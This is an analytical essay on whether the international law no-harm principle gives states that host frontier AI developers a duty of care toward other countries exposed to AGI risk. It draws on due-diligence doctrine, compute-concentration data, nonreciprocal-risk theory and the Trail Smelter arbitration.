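# The international no-harm principle and the unequal exposure of countries to AGI risk

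## How international law assigns duties for harm that crosses borders

Under the no-harm principle of international law, a state must take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not significantly harm other states or areas beyond any state, such as the high seas. The principle grew out of disputes between neighbouring states, many over pollution. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, applied it to climate change. Some lawyers now ask whether it also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all intellectual work at least as well as people. The companies trying to build AGI are based in a few countries, but a catastrophe from it could harm people everywhere.

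Laid out in steps, the claim runs as follows:

1. Developing AGI carries a risk of catastrophe.
2. That risk reaches every country, including those with no part in the work.
3. A few states host the developers and could restrain them.
4. States must prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other states.
5. So the host states owe all the others a duty of care over AGI development, and they may be breaching it.

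Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, which evidence about AI systems and governments can support or undermine. Step 4 is a legal claim. Step 5 is both, because whether a host state is in breach depends on how much care the law requires and how much the state has taken. A government can dispute the conclusion by denying that AGI is dangerous, denying that the law covers AI, or arguing that it already takes enough care.

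Cross-border river pollution is a much older problem with a similar structure. For example, a privately owned dye factory stands on a river in the imaginary country of Upland, a few kilometres upstream of the border with Lowland. The factory keeps its waste in open ponds, and people in Lowland drink from the river. Lawyers call Upland the state of origin and Lowland the exposed state. Poisoned water on Lowland's side of the border would be transboundary harm.

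### Treaties, custom and general principles

Lowland needs a rule that binds Upland. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists three main sources of such rules: treaties, custom and general principles of law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. If Upland and Lowland had signed one capping the dye in the river, their lawyers would look to it first. General principles are ideas that national legal systems share, such as good faith, and judges use them mainly to fill gaps. Customary international law is unwritten and binds states even if they have signed nothing. The argument about AGI relies on custom because exposed states cannot make a host state join a treaty.

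The usual test for custom comes from *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law. The test has two parts, and each needs its own evidence. First, there must be a general practice, which means that states' conduct is widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not have lasted a minimum number of years. Second, states must follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call opinio juris. Practice includes statutes, diplomatic letters, court rulings, conduct on the ground and sometimes inaction, but not the conduct of companies.

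Suppose that upstream states everywhere inspect their riverside factories. If they do so only to protect their own fisheries, the practice binds nobody. It starts to look like customary law if they also tell their neighbours that the law obliges them to inspect. A UN resolution calling for inspections could be evidence that states believe they have this obligation, but it cannot create custom by itself. Judgments of international courts also help identify what the custom is. A state that objected clearly and persistently while the custom was forming is not bound by it, but a state that objects only afterwards is.

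Customary law is settled on cross-border harm from a factory. The International Court of Justice has held repeatedly that a state must use the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. This rule is harder to apply to AGI because some of the feared catastrophes, such as an AI system disabling power grids, would not travel through air or water. Lawyers who want a wider rule can cite the Corfu Channel judgment of 1949, which is not limited to environmental harm. In that case, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

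Specialists have not settled how far it reaches. In 2025 the Commission took up the subject under the title *Due diligence in international law* and put Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, in charge of it. In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether the Court had opened the door to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. Ridings produced a first report in 2026, which the legal committee of the UN General Assembly was due to discuss from 26 October. States have been asked for examples of their practice.

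Another member of the Commission, Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, suggested treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and due diligence as the standard for judging whether a state has complied. The principle of prevention would be the environmental version of the no-harm rule, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess environmental impact. Oyarzábal also warned that environmental rules might be distorted when applied to other fields. An analysis in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, argues that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory. That hedge seems right, because the duty in step 4 is firm law for pollution but a plausible and unsettled reading for AI.

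### When a private company does the harm

State responsibility means the legal consequences that follow when a state breaks an international obligation. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, completed in 2001, sets two conditions. An act or omission must be attributable to the state, meaning that it counts as the state's own, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations.

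The dye factory is privately owned, so a spill is not in itself an act of Upland. In its commentary on the 2001 articles, the International Law Commission said that private conduct is kept separate from the state's because this limits responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and because it recognises the autonomy of people acting on their own account. A company's conduct can still count as the state's in some cases. If national law gives a railway company police powers, its policing counts as the state's conduct, though its ticket sales do not. A company's conduct also counts as the state's if the state instructed it, or directed or controlled the specific operation.

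An organization's actions do not count as acts of a state just because the state funds or owns it. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice declined to treat everything the contra rebels did as the conduct of the United States, despite heavy American subsidies, because it had no clear evidence of sufficient control. By the same reasoning, public subsidies or a government shareholding would not make an AI company's training run (the computation that produces a new model) an act of the host state. For that, officials would have to direct the run or use the state's stake in the company to bring it about.

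The state remains responsible for its own failures, however. In the Commission's example, a government is not responsible for the seizure of an embassy by private individuals, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. The International Court of Justice reasoned the same way in its climate opinion. Due diligence requires states to regulate private actors, so a claimant can rely on the state's own failure to regulate and does not need to attribute a company's conduct to the state. Lowland's complaint is therefore that Upland should have refused the factory's permit or sent inspectors. Upland cannot excuse a breach of international law by showing that the factory obeyed Upland's laws or that a province issued the permit.

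Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, describes this as a third way between making a community answer for everything its members do and making it answer only for conduct that formally counts as its own. This middle position also follows from the control that sovereignty gives a state over its territory. Because Lowland may not send its own inspectors across the border, nobody will police the factory if Upland does not.

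### Duties of conduct, duties of result and strict liability

A river treaty might fix a maximum amount of dye in the water at the border. This would be a duty of result, so Upland would breach it if a single reading exceeded the limit, however hard it had tried to comply. The customary duty to prevent harm is a duty of conduct. A state breaches it by failing to take the measures within its power, but not if it takes them and harm still occurs. The Court cautioned in 2025 that the two kinds of duty are not strictly separate and that neither is automatically more demanding.

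Due diligence requires more than good intentions. Upland needs hazardous waste laws, officials to administer them, a way to enforce them, and enough vigilance to make sure the system works. It must also assess the risk and, where appropriate, notify and consult Lowland. If Upland does all this and an earthquake that no engineer expected cracks the ponds, it has broken no rule, even though Lowland's water is undrinkable.

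Suppose that Upland has an excellent statute but no inspectors, and that nothing has leaked yet. The duty already applies, because the Court held that a risk of significant future harm is enough to trigger it. Lawyers disagree, however, about how much the principle of prevention constrains a state before any damage occurs. This disagreement matters a great deal for AGI, because a claim that arises only after a global catastrophe would do little for the people it was meant to protect.

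A breach does not guarantee compensation either. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, which Besson quotes, the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide because it had significant means of influencing the Bosnian Serb authorities and did not use them. The judges still refused to award money, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that using those means would have averted the genocide. Lowland would face the same difficulty if Upland could argue that the ponds would have burst even after a proper inspection. A state harmed by an AI system would have to show what a better regulator would have caught, and would probably need the company's records to do so.

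Strict liability, by contrast, is a duty to pay for damage whether or not anyone was at fault, so it would cover the earthquake spill. The International Law Commission (2001) limited its articles on state responsibility to wrongful conduct, but noted that states may sometimes have to compensate for the effects of conduct that no rule prohibits. The Court observed in 2025 that strict liability appears mostly in national laws and in treaties on particular sectors, and that it falls mostly on private operators. It did not accept that the "polluter pays" principle applies directly between states without a treaty, though it left open that forms of strict liability may be developing. For now, Lowland would therefore struggle to recover anything from Upland for the spill. AI has a similar gap. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that compensation and liability for cross-border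 AI harm remain poorly worked out in theory and have few institutions behind them.

### How much care a state owes

Every state owes a minimum of diligence, and how much more it owes depends on the circumstances. In Besson's account, the main factors are the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the likelihood and severity of the harm. The vulnerability of the people exposed can raise the standard further, as it might for a town in Lowland with no other source of water.

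Knowledge includes what a state should have known. The factory's location in Upland does not prove that Upland knew of a leak. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws this point from the Corfu Channel case. But the Court held in its climate opinion that due diligence requires states to seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk, within their capabilities. An Upland ministry that never asked what was in the ponds therefore has a weak excuse for not knowing, and by the same logic so would a host state that never examined what its AI companies' models can do.

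A state's duty grows with its capacity, so a rich state with a well-staffed government has to do more than a poor one. The duty also grows with control, which is usually strongest over activity on a state's own territory. If an Upland company ran the same factory in a third country, Upland could regulate it only through the company's nationality and would owe less. This complicates step 3 of the argument, because an AI company can have its headquarters in one country and train its models on computers in another, so each government has only partial control.

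The Court assesses the likelihood and severity of possible harm together, and the standard becomes more demanding as either increases. A pond with a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning a city may therefore call for more care than one that is certain to tint the river slightly every spring. The harm people fear from AGI is about as severe as harm can be, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. That uncertainty does not excuse a host state, because the Court, following the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, accepted that a state fails in its diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This application of the precautionary principle makes it easier for an exposed state to show that some care is due, but gives much less guidance on how much.

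Due diligence also has an upper limit. Besson argues that it cannot place a disproportionate burden on a state, and that cost, legal constraints and other people's rights all help determine what is reasonable, though she resists reducing this to an economic calculation. A dispute over AGI could well depend on this limit. Mandatory testing of dangerous models is easy to defend as a reasonable measure. A halt to development would burden the host state far more, and an exposed state would probably have to show that no milder measure could reduce the risk.

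### Consent to jurisdiction

Suppose Lowland has a strong case because Upland knew about the ponds, had the money to inspect them and did nothing. International courts can still hear the case only if both states have consented. Two states can agree to submit an existing dispute. A state can also accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance by a general declaration, or join a treaty with a clause that provides for disputes under that treaty to go to the Court or to arbitration. The UN climate convention has a clause of this kind. Such a clause covers only disputes under its own treaty, so one in a shipping agreement would probably not help Lowland with its drinking water.

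If Upland has not consented to the court hearing the dispute, the case ends before the judges consider the river. Upland still has its duty, and Lowland can invoke it in protests and negotiations.

An advisory opinion, which is a court's answer to a legal question from an authorised body such as the UN General Assembly, avoids part of this difficulty. It has no defendant, so no state can block it by withholding consent to be sued. The answer is not binding, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, says the 2025 climate opinion carries substantial legal and political weight. In that opinion the Court described in general terms what states must do and what follows if they fail, but did not decide whether any particular state had broken the law.

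## Where frontier AI is built and who bears the risk

Step 3 of the argument is that a few states host the companies trying to build AGI and could restrain them. Recent data strongly support the claim that a few states host these companies, but it is harder to show that those states could restrain them, because control is often split between governments.

### Countries that host frontier developers

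The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, covers 95 notable AI models released in 2025. The United States accounts for 50, China for 30 and South Korea for 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

These counts are rough. Researchers picked the models by hand, and a model counts towards a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country. "Notable" is also a broader category than "frontier". A model can qualify by being widely cited, so a country with one notable model may have no company close to building AGI.

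Counting the computing power used for training gives a shorter list. A chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, which adds up estimates for notable models year by year, shows the United States and China with nearly all of it. The chart relies on estimates because American developers have stopped reporting the figure for their recent models.

The United Kingdom is hard to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Stanford HAI credits DeepMind's models to Google when it ranks organisations. If a dangerous system came out of research in London, the United Kingdom could be a state of origin even though the parent company is American. It therefore makes sense to use two lists of possible states of origin, a short one with the United States and China and a longer one that adds the United Kingdom, France, Canada and South Korea.

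### How computing power is divided

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States. About 10% ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the United States acquired 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger when measured by number of chips, at about 18% of the world's total, but it relies more on weaker models. Smuggling makes its position uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

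Other measures give a similar picture. Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026. Counts of all data centres are a much less useful measure of AI power. They put Germany (529) ahead of China (449), but Stanford HAI warns that such counts ignore size and computing capacity.

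The owners and users of AI computing power can be in different countries from the machines themselves. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can often rent these machines remotely. For example, a French company could train a model in Texas on chips owned by Oracle.

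In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared 47 countries and territories and found large gaps between the AI supply chain positions held by a country's companies and those located on its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

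Unlike almost any other country, the United States has the AI companies, the machines they use and the owners mostly within its own borders. Its export controls also already affect which countries can buy the best chips. The US government would therefore have trouble arguing that it lacks the means to regulate AI, although this doesn't prove that it could safely stop a particular training run. China has similar authority over its own developers, but they have much less computing power.

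### How many people live elsewhere

In round figures for 2026, the world has 8.3 billion people. The United States has 350 million, China 1.41 billion, the United Kingdom and France about 70 million each, South Korea 50 million and Canada 40 million. Subtracting the populations of the states of origin from the world total gives the number of people who live outside them.

To turn this into expected harm, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that AGI causes human extinction. This number is illustrative, and many people who work on AI would put the risk far higher or far lower. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die, so the world total is 0.001 × 8.3 billion, or 8.3 million.

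| States of origin | People living elsewhere | Share of humanity | Expected deaths elsewhere, at an illustrative 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.95 billion | 96% | 7.95 million |
| United States and China | 6.54 billion | 79% | 6.54 million |
| The above plus the United Kingdom, France, Canada and South Korea | 6.31 billion | 76% | 6.31 million |

The expected figure of 8.3 million deaths in this example is an average over two possible outcomes, with a 99.9% chance that nobody dies and a 0.1% chance that everybody does. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

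The shares in the third column are the same whatever the probability. At 1%, the world total would be 83 million expected deaths, with 79% still outside the United States and China. The shares also depend very little on the disputed cases. Adding China to the list of host countries lowers the share outside it by 17 percentage points, but adding the next four countries lowers it by only about three more. Whether Britain or Canada hosts a frontier developer therefore affects those two governments' duties, but has little bearing on the claim that most of the people at risk live outside the host countries.

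### Fletcher's test of nonreciprocal risk

A risk is not unfair just because it has many foreign victims. People endanger one another all the time, on roads for example, and nobody owes compensation for ordinary driving. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American law professor George Fletcher offered a way to separate the risks people must put up with from the ones they can complain about. He was writing about tort law, the part of domestic law under which injured people sue for compensation.

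Fletcher argued that victims have a right to compensation when the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed in return. He called such risks nonreciprocal. A pilot imposes a nonreciprocal risk on people in the houses below, who do not endanger the aircraft. Two pilots flying near each other impose roughly equal risks of collision, so neither can recover damages from the other without showing negligence. The test rests on a principle of equal security, under which each person should have as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else.

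Under the rival view, which Fletcher called the paradigm of reasonableness, the family under the flight path must bear its own loss if flying does more good than harm overall. Fletcher thought this ignored fairness to the family. Under Fletcher's test, the usefulness of aviation is a reason to let the plane fly, but not to refuse compensation when it crashes.

The test can be applied to states by analogy, though it is a moral theory and binds no government. Kenya hosts no frontier developer. If a training run in the United States could kill people in Kenya, and nothing in Kenya poses a comparable danger to Americans, the risk is nonreciprocal. The same training run could be a reciprocal risk to China, because the two countries, like the two pilots, expose each other to a similar danger. The American contribution is probably larger, judging by the figures on computing power. On Fletcher's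 view, neither country could complain about ordinary AI development by the other, only about an unusually reckless project.

Stanford HAI finds that more governments are pursuing sovereign AI, meaning the national capacity to build and run the technology. If Kenya built its own frontier system, it would make the world more dangerous and so weaken its complaint against the United States.

Fletcher allowed two excuses, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. A host government might plead compulsion by saying that a rival's programme leaves it no choice. But Fletcher's example was a taxi driver who jumped from a moving cab to escape a gunman, and a race that a state has chosen to run for years bears little resemblance to that sudden emergency. Ignorance is also hard to plead after years of public warnings. Even a valid excuse only releases the party who caused the risk from paying compensation,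 and does not make the risk fair to the victim.

The analogy is weakest when applied to remedies. Fletcher held that victims of a nonreciprocal risk are entitled to compensation but not to a ban on the activity, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others. Compensation could work for a disaster that most people survive, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The theory therefore explains why Kenya has a complaint but provides no useful remedy in the worst case.

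Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, a friendly but severe critique of Fletcher, argues that to know whether two neighbours impose equal risks, one would have to add up everything dangerous that each of them does, and that there is no principled way to decide which risks are of the same kind. The same problem arises between states. An American negotiator could answer an exposed state by citing that state's own carbon emissions, virus laboratories or nuclear weapons. This reply would be weak against Kenya, because nothing there plausibly threatens to kill everyone. It would be harder to dismiss if made to India, which has nuclear weapons and is on neither list of states of origin.

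Hurd also argues that a risk wrongs nobody until it causes harm. If Fletcher's principle were right, Hurd says, people should pay for the risks they create even when nothing goes wrong, and tort law has never worked that way. That may be a fair criticism of a theory of compensation, but it is a weaker objection to the no-harm duty, which applies before any harm occurs. For AGI, payment in advance even has an advantage, because the victims of an extinction could not be compensated afterwards.

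The case does not depend entirely on Fletcher. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care about nonreciprocity as such, and holds that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. Avoidability counts heavily against the states of origin, because they can regulate their developers and exposed states cannot. Whether the distribution of benefits also counts against them is more debatable.

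When exposed states complain about AGI, they tend to conflate four asymmetries, in exposure, benefit, control and consent. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

### Exposure

Extinction would threaten every individual equally. In the example above, someone in Ohio and someone in Nairobi would have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. The exposure is unequal between populations as groups, because many more people live outside the states of origin than in them. A smaller catastrophe might well affect individuals unequally too, since a country with few engineers and small reserves would recover more slowly from a collapsed power grid. The population figures do not show this, however.

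Fletcher's test is based on the risk each side imposes on the other and excludes the risk a side takes with its own life. Fletcher would hold an airline liable for a house its plane crashed into, even if the pilot also died. Defenders of the host states can fairly say that an AI catastrophe would kill Americans too, so their government already has every reason to be careful, but the danger to Americans does not change the result of the test.

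Self-interest does give some protection. Suppose a safety measure would halve the illustrative risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would prevent 175,000 expected deaths in the United States and 4.15 million worldwide. If officials value each life at $10 million, the measure is worth $1.75 trillion to a government that counts only Americans and $41.5 trillion to one that counts everybody. Both governments would fund the measure if it cost $1 trillion, but only the second would if it cost $5 trillion. A selfish but rational host state would therefore do a great deal about safety, but much less than the rest of the world would want.

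### Benefits and the cost of delay

Exposed countries also gain from AI. People in nearly 150 countries use it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). But the gains are unequal so far. The United Nations warns that a handful of advanced economies are capturing most of them, according to Firstpost's *AI investment is reshaping world economy* (2026). UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, also describes the benefits as highly concentrated and projects that the market will reach $4.8 trillion.

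This evidence suggests that the benefits of present-day AI are unevenly distributed, but it cannot establish who would gain from AGI, which might produce medicines that spread everywhere or profits that go mostly to shareholders. Using a chatbot is also not much of a reason to accept an extinction risk from future AI, because a nurse in Nairobi could keep using the existing model whether or not anyone trains a far more powerful one.

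A better objection is that delaying AGI could lead to deaths in the countries that the no-harm principle is supposed to protect. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, most of them outside the states of origin, and AGI might prevent some of those deaths. Suppose a one-year delay removed all of the illustrative 0.1% risk, saving 8.3 million expected lives. The delay would lose as many lives as it saved if AGI would otherwise have prevented about 14% of that year's deaths. If the delay removed only half the risk, the figure would be about 7%.

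Those thresholds are high for a single year, but not absurdly high for a technology that its developers hope will transform medicine. They are based on the assumption that the benefits would arrive at once and reach poor countries as fast as rich ones, which would be unusual. They also leave out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and comparatively little from a delay. On balance, the objection is a good reason to prefer cheap, quick safety measures over a long halt. It is also a reason to ask exposed countries which they would choose, since most of the lives at stake on both sides are theirs. The 2001 articles on prevention set out how international law balances such interests.

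### Control and the supply chain

The evidence is strongest for unequal control over frontier AI. Two countries account for about 82% of the computing power acquired since 2022 and nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. Most governments could not slow a frontier developer through domestic regulation.

Some countries outside the two lists still help build these systems, so one may reasonably ask whether they can complain about a danger they contribute to. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. Two of the three leading makers of the fast memory those chips need, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. In other countries, investment funds put money into the developers and workers label data for them.

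A sensible way to sort these cases is by what would happen if the country withdrew. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, future training runs would slow sharply, though developers could keep using the chips they have. Taiwan is therefore more than a bystander and arguably has some duty of care of its own. If data workers in one country went on strike, developers would probably hire others elsewhere. An investor falls in between, since selling shares rarely stops a project but a large shareholder may have a say in how it is run.

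A strict view of complicity, which also counts suppliers, changes the population figures very little. The generous list would still exclude about 74% of humanity if it included Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chips or the machines that make them. It would also be harsh to count a whole population as complicit because one company in the country sells a component.

### Consent by governments and by people

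UNCTAD reports that 118 countries lack representation in AI governance. This is good evidence that most states have had little say, though representation would not let a state veto a training run. Some governments took public positions on AGI in 2026, but none of the exposed states has agreed to accept a risk of extinction on its people's behalf. A country does not agree to that risk by buying AI services, just as a person who buys an airline ticket does not consent to a plane crashing into their house.

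Suppose Kenya's government did agree, perhaps in return for cheap access to the technology. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, conduct is not wrongful towards a state that has validly consented to it, provided it stays within the limits of that consent. Kenya could then no longer claim that the United States had breached a duty owed to it. Uganda still could, because Kenya can give up only its own claim. For a risk that reaches every country, the United States would need the consent of nearly 200 governments.

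It is less clear that the agreement would settle anything for Kenyans themselves. Governments accept risks for their people, such as when they license a nuclear power station. Public life would be impossible if every resident could veto such risks, since even an ambulance service imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. Requiring everyone's consent is therefore too strict a standard, for AGI as for anything else.

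But the usual reasons for letting a government accept a risk for its people are weaker when the risk is extinction. Voters who dislike a power station can elect a government that closes it, and neighbours who lose out can be compensated, but neither is possible after extinction. Some governments are not accountable to their people, and no government has a clear mandate to risk the lives of the entire population, including its children. For its consent to carry moral weight, a government would at least have to know what the developers know about the risk, answer to its people for the decision, and be able to withdraw while withdrawal could still make a difference. A deal signed by a few ministers in exchange for computing power would meet none of these conditions.

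The same doubts apply inside the states of origin. No American has individually agreed to the risk, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their national government out. American voters can at least punish a government that regulates badly, which gives them a small share of control that people in Nairobi lack. But even if everyone in the United States could vote, including children and non-citizens, they would be only about 4% of the people at risk.

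## The Trail Smelter arbitration

Most accounts of the no-harm principle begin with a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border. Its fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, onto farms and forests whose owners had never agreed to the risk. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal stated a rule that international lawyers still quote.

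### The dispute and the 1935 convention

The Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada had owned the plant since 1906. It built two 409-foot stacks, in 1925 and 1927, and greatly increased production. Sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941). Each ton of sulphur makes about two tons of sulphur dioxide, a gas that injures crops and trees.

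A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, accepted that its fumes were doing damage and paid some farmers. The payments stopped after August 1928, perhaps because local people had formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. Farmers who tried to sue ran into problems of jurisdiction, as Miller's *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* recounts, and asked their representatives in Congress for help.

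In 1928 the two governments referred the dispute to the International Joint Commission, a body they had created to deal with problems along their border. The commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931) recommended a payment of US$350,000 for all damage up to 1 January 1932. It also recommended that the company finish three sulphuric acid plants, which together with a small pilot plant would capture about 35% of the sulphur, and keep adding equipment until the fumes did no damage in the United States, not counting occasional damage in unusual weather. The US government objected to that exception, and complained in February 1933 that the smelter was still doing harm.

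The two governments signed a convention on 15 April 1935. Canada agreed to pay the $350,000, and a tribunal with a Belgian chairman, one American and one Canadian would settle the rest. It had to decide whether the smelter had done damage since the start of 1932, how much Canada owed for it, whether the smelter had to stop causing damage, and under what rules it should operate.

### The award of 1938

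The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In April 1938 the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4% of that, for damage from January 1932 to October 1937. The award included $16,000 for timberland and $62,000 for other land. Including the earlier payment, Canada paid $428,000 in compensation for the smelter's fumes.

Much of the difference was a matter of proof. Everyone agreed that the trees were in poor condition, but American experts mostly blamed sulphur dioxide, while Canadian experts blamed insects, drought, fires and bad logging. The tribunal thought each side might have somewhat overemphasized its own explanation. It put more trust in automatic recorders that both governments had installed, which showed when the gas arrived and how concentrated it was. Once it was satisfied that the fumes had done damage, it was willing to estimate the amount.

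The tribunal refused to compensate shopkeepers who had lost trade because their customers were poorer, since it considered such losses too indirect. It also refused to pay for the American government's investigations. The United States had asked for $89,655 for this work up to June 1936 alone, more than the entire award. Under this precedent, an exposed state that hired engineers to test foreign AI models could win its case but receive less than it had spent on the tests.

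### The 1941 holding and its two limits

In its final award, on 11 March 1941, the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and said the Canadian government had a duty to ensure that the conduct complied with international law.

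The first limit excludes trivial complaints, though the tribunal set no threshold for seriousness. The second is a standard of proof borrowed from American law, stricter than "more likely than not". The United States had claimed a further $34,807 for 1937 to 1940. The tribunal reviewed the recorder data and field reports, decided that the United States had not proved any injury to crops or trees in those years, and awarded nothing.

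The tribunal had very little international law to apply. Murray, in *The Trail Smelter Case*, calls the dispute the first air pollution case to come before an international tribunal, and the arbitrators could not find an international decision on water pollution either. They turned to several US Supreme Court decisions on pollution disputes between American states. The convention required them to apply American law alongside international law, and they thought the comparison fair because each American state keeps some sovereign rights over its land and air. When Georgia sued two copper smelters in Tennessee, for example, the Supreme Court held that a sovereign could reasonably demand that outsiders not pollute its air on a great scale.

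The tribunal took its standard of proof from a suit by New York against New Jersey over a plan to discharge sewage into New York Bay. New York lost because equally reliable experts disagreed about whether the discharge would pollute the water. This makes the 1941 holding harder to use against AGI, because experts also disagree about the danger of AGI, and New York's claim too concerned harm that had not happened yet.

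The tribunal also cited a Swiss case about risk. The canton of Soleure had sued neighbouring Argovia over a shooting range that endangered Soleure's territory. The Swiss federal court stopped the shooting but later ruled that it could resume once Argovia had completed its planned improvements. The court said that Soleure went too far in demanding the removal of all danger, and that a range near the boundary needed no more precautions than one in the middle of a canton. If that standard applied to AGI, a host government could defend itself by showing that it protected foreigners as carefully as its own citizens, even if the risk to the whole world justified greater precautions.

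### How the smelter kept running

In theory Canada could have closed the smelter, but Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) point out in *Pollution* that this would have devastated mining in British Columbia. The tribunal instead looked for a way to let the plant operate without causing damage across the border, and in 1938 it admitted that it did not yet know how.

The tribunal therefore ordered a trial period at Canada's expense. Two scientists, Reginald Dean and Robert Swain, could direct how the smelter ran and change their instructions as they learned more. Their team studied the air with balloons, aeroplanes and gas recorders, and found that the fumes reached American farms in two ways. In winter the gas usually drifted slowly down the valley and took two to eight hours to reach the town of Northport, so a recorder near the smelter gave enough warning to cut emissions. In the growing season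 the gas tended to collect high above the valley overnight and come down everywhere at once when the morning sun warmed the ground. The recorders gave little or no warning of this, so the only protection was to prevent the gas from building up.

The permanent rules of 1941 reflected these findings:

- The smelter's hourly limit ranged from zero to 11 tons of sulphur, depending on the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence of the air.
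- If the nearest recorder showed at least 0.3 parts per million for two 20-minute periods in a row during the growing season, and the wind was unfavourable, the smelter had to cut emissions by four tons an hour. If turbulence was also bad, it had to stop them completely.
- The company had to keep its instrument records and send both governments a monthly summary, and investigators from either country could inspect the plant.
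- From 1943, either government could ask for a change in the rules. If the other refused, a panel of two or three scientists would make a binding decision.

Even if the smelter followed the rules, Canada would owe compensation for any damage it caused, provided that the two governments agreed on how to handle the claims. The United States had asked for a fixed sum to be paid automatically whenever the recorders' readings passed a certain level, but the tribunal thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

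The rules needed a correction within weeks. Dean and Swain noticed that the zero limit, read literally, would shut down the whole plant, because small amounts of gas always escape from its furnaces. The tribunal confirmed that the limits applied only to the roasting plants.

The regime's benefit is hard to judge because emissions had already fallen before the trial period began in 1938. The company had built equipment to capture sulphur, which cut emissions to about 4,850 tons a month in 1937, half the 1930 level. It had also timed its emissions to the weather since about 1934. The tribunal found no proof of crop damage in 1937. The capture equipment probably accounted for most of the improvement, and the regime mainly controlled when the remaining gas could be released.

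### Doubts about its value as precedent

Criddle and Fox-Decent call the holding a "canonical cornerstone" of international environmental law. Mickelson (1994) is much less impressed in *Rereading Trail Smelter*, and another scholar, Ian Brownlie, called the case "overworked". Canada had accepted liability in the convention, although it denied that the smelter had done any damage after 1931. Mickelson cites the legal scholar Alfred Rubin, who thought the real precedent was Canada's agreement to pay, not the tribunal's decision. The choice of American law was partly tactical, since Canada's negotiators feared that Canadian courts had been too hard on industry.

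The tribunal's use of American cases is also open to criticism because, unlike independent countries, American states belong to a federation with a court that can bind them all. The arbitrators recognized this and said they would follow the Supreme Court only where no contrary international rule existed, but the absence of a contrary rule is weak evidence that countries had accepted the no-harm rule.

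Miller replies that the case illustrates a customary rule and is not the source of it. That is a good answer for pollution, because states have restated the rule many times since, beginning with the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, and it would survive if everyone stopped citing the case. The answer is less helpful for extending the rule to a new kind of harm, where there is less later practice to rely on and the wording of the award matters again.

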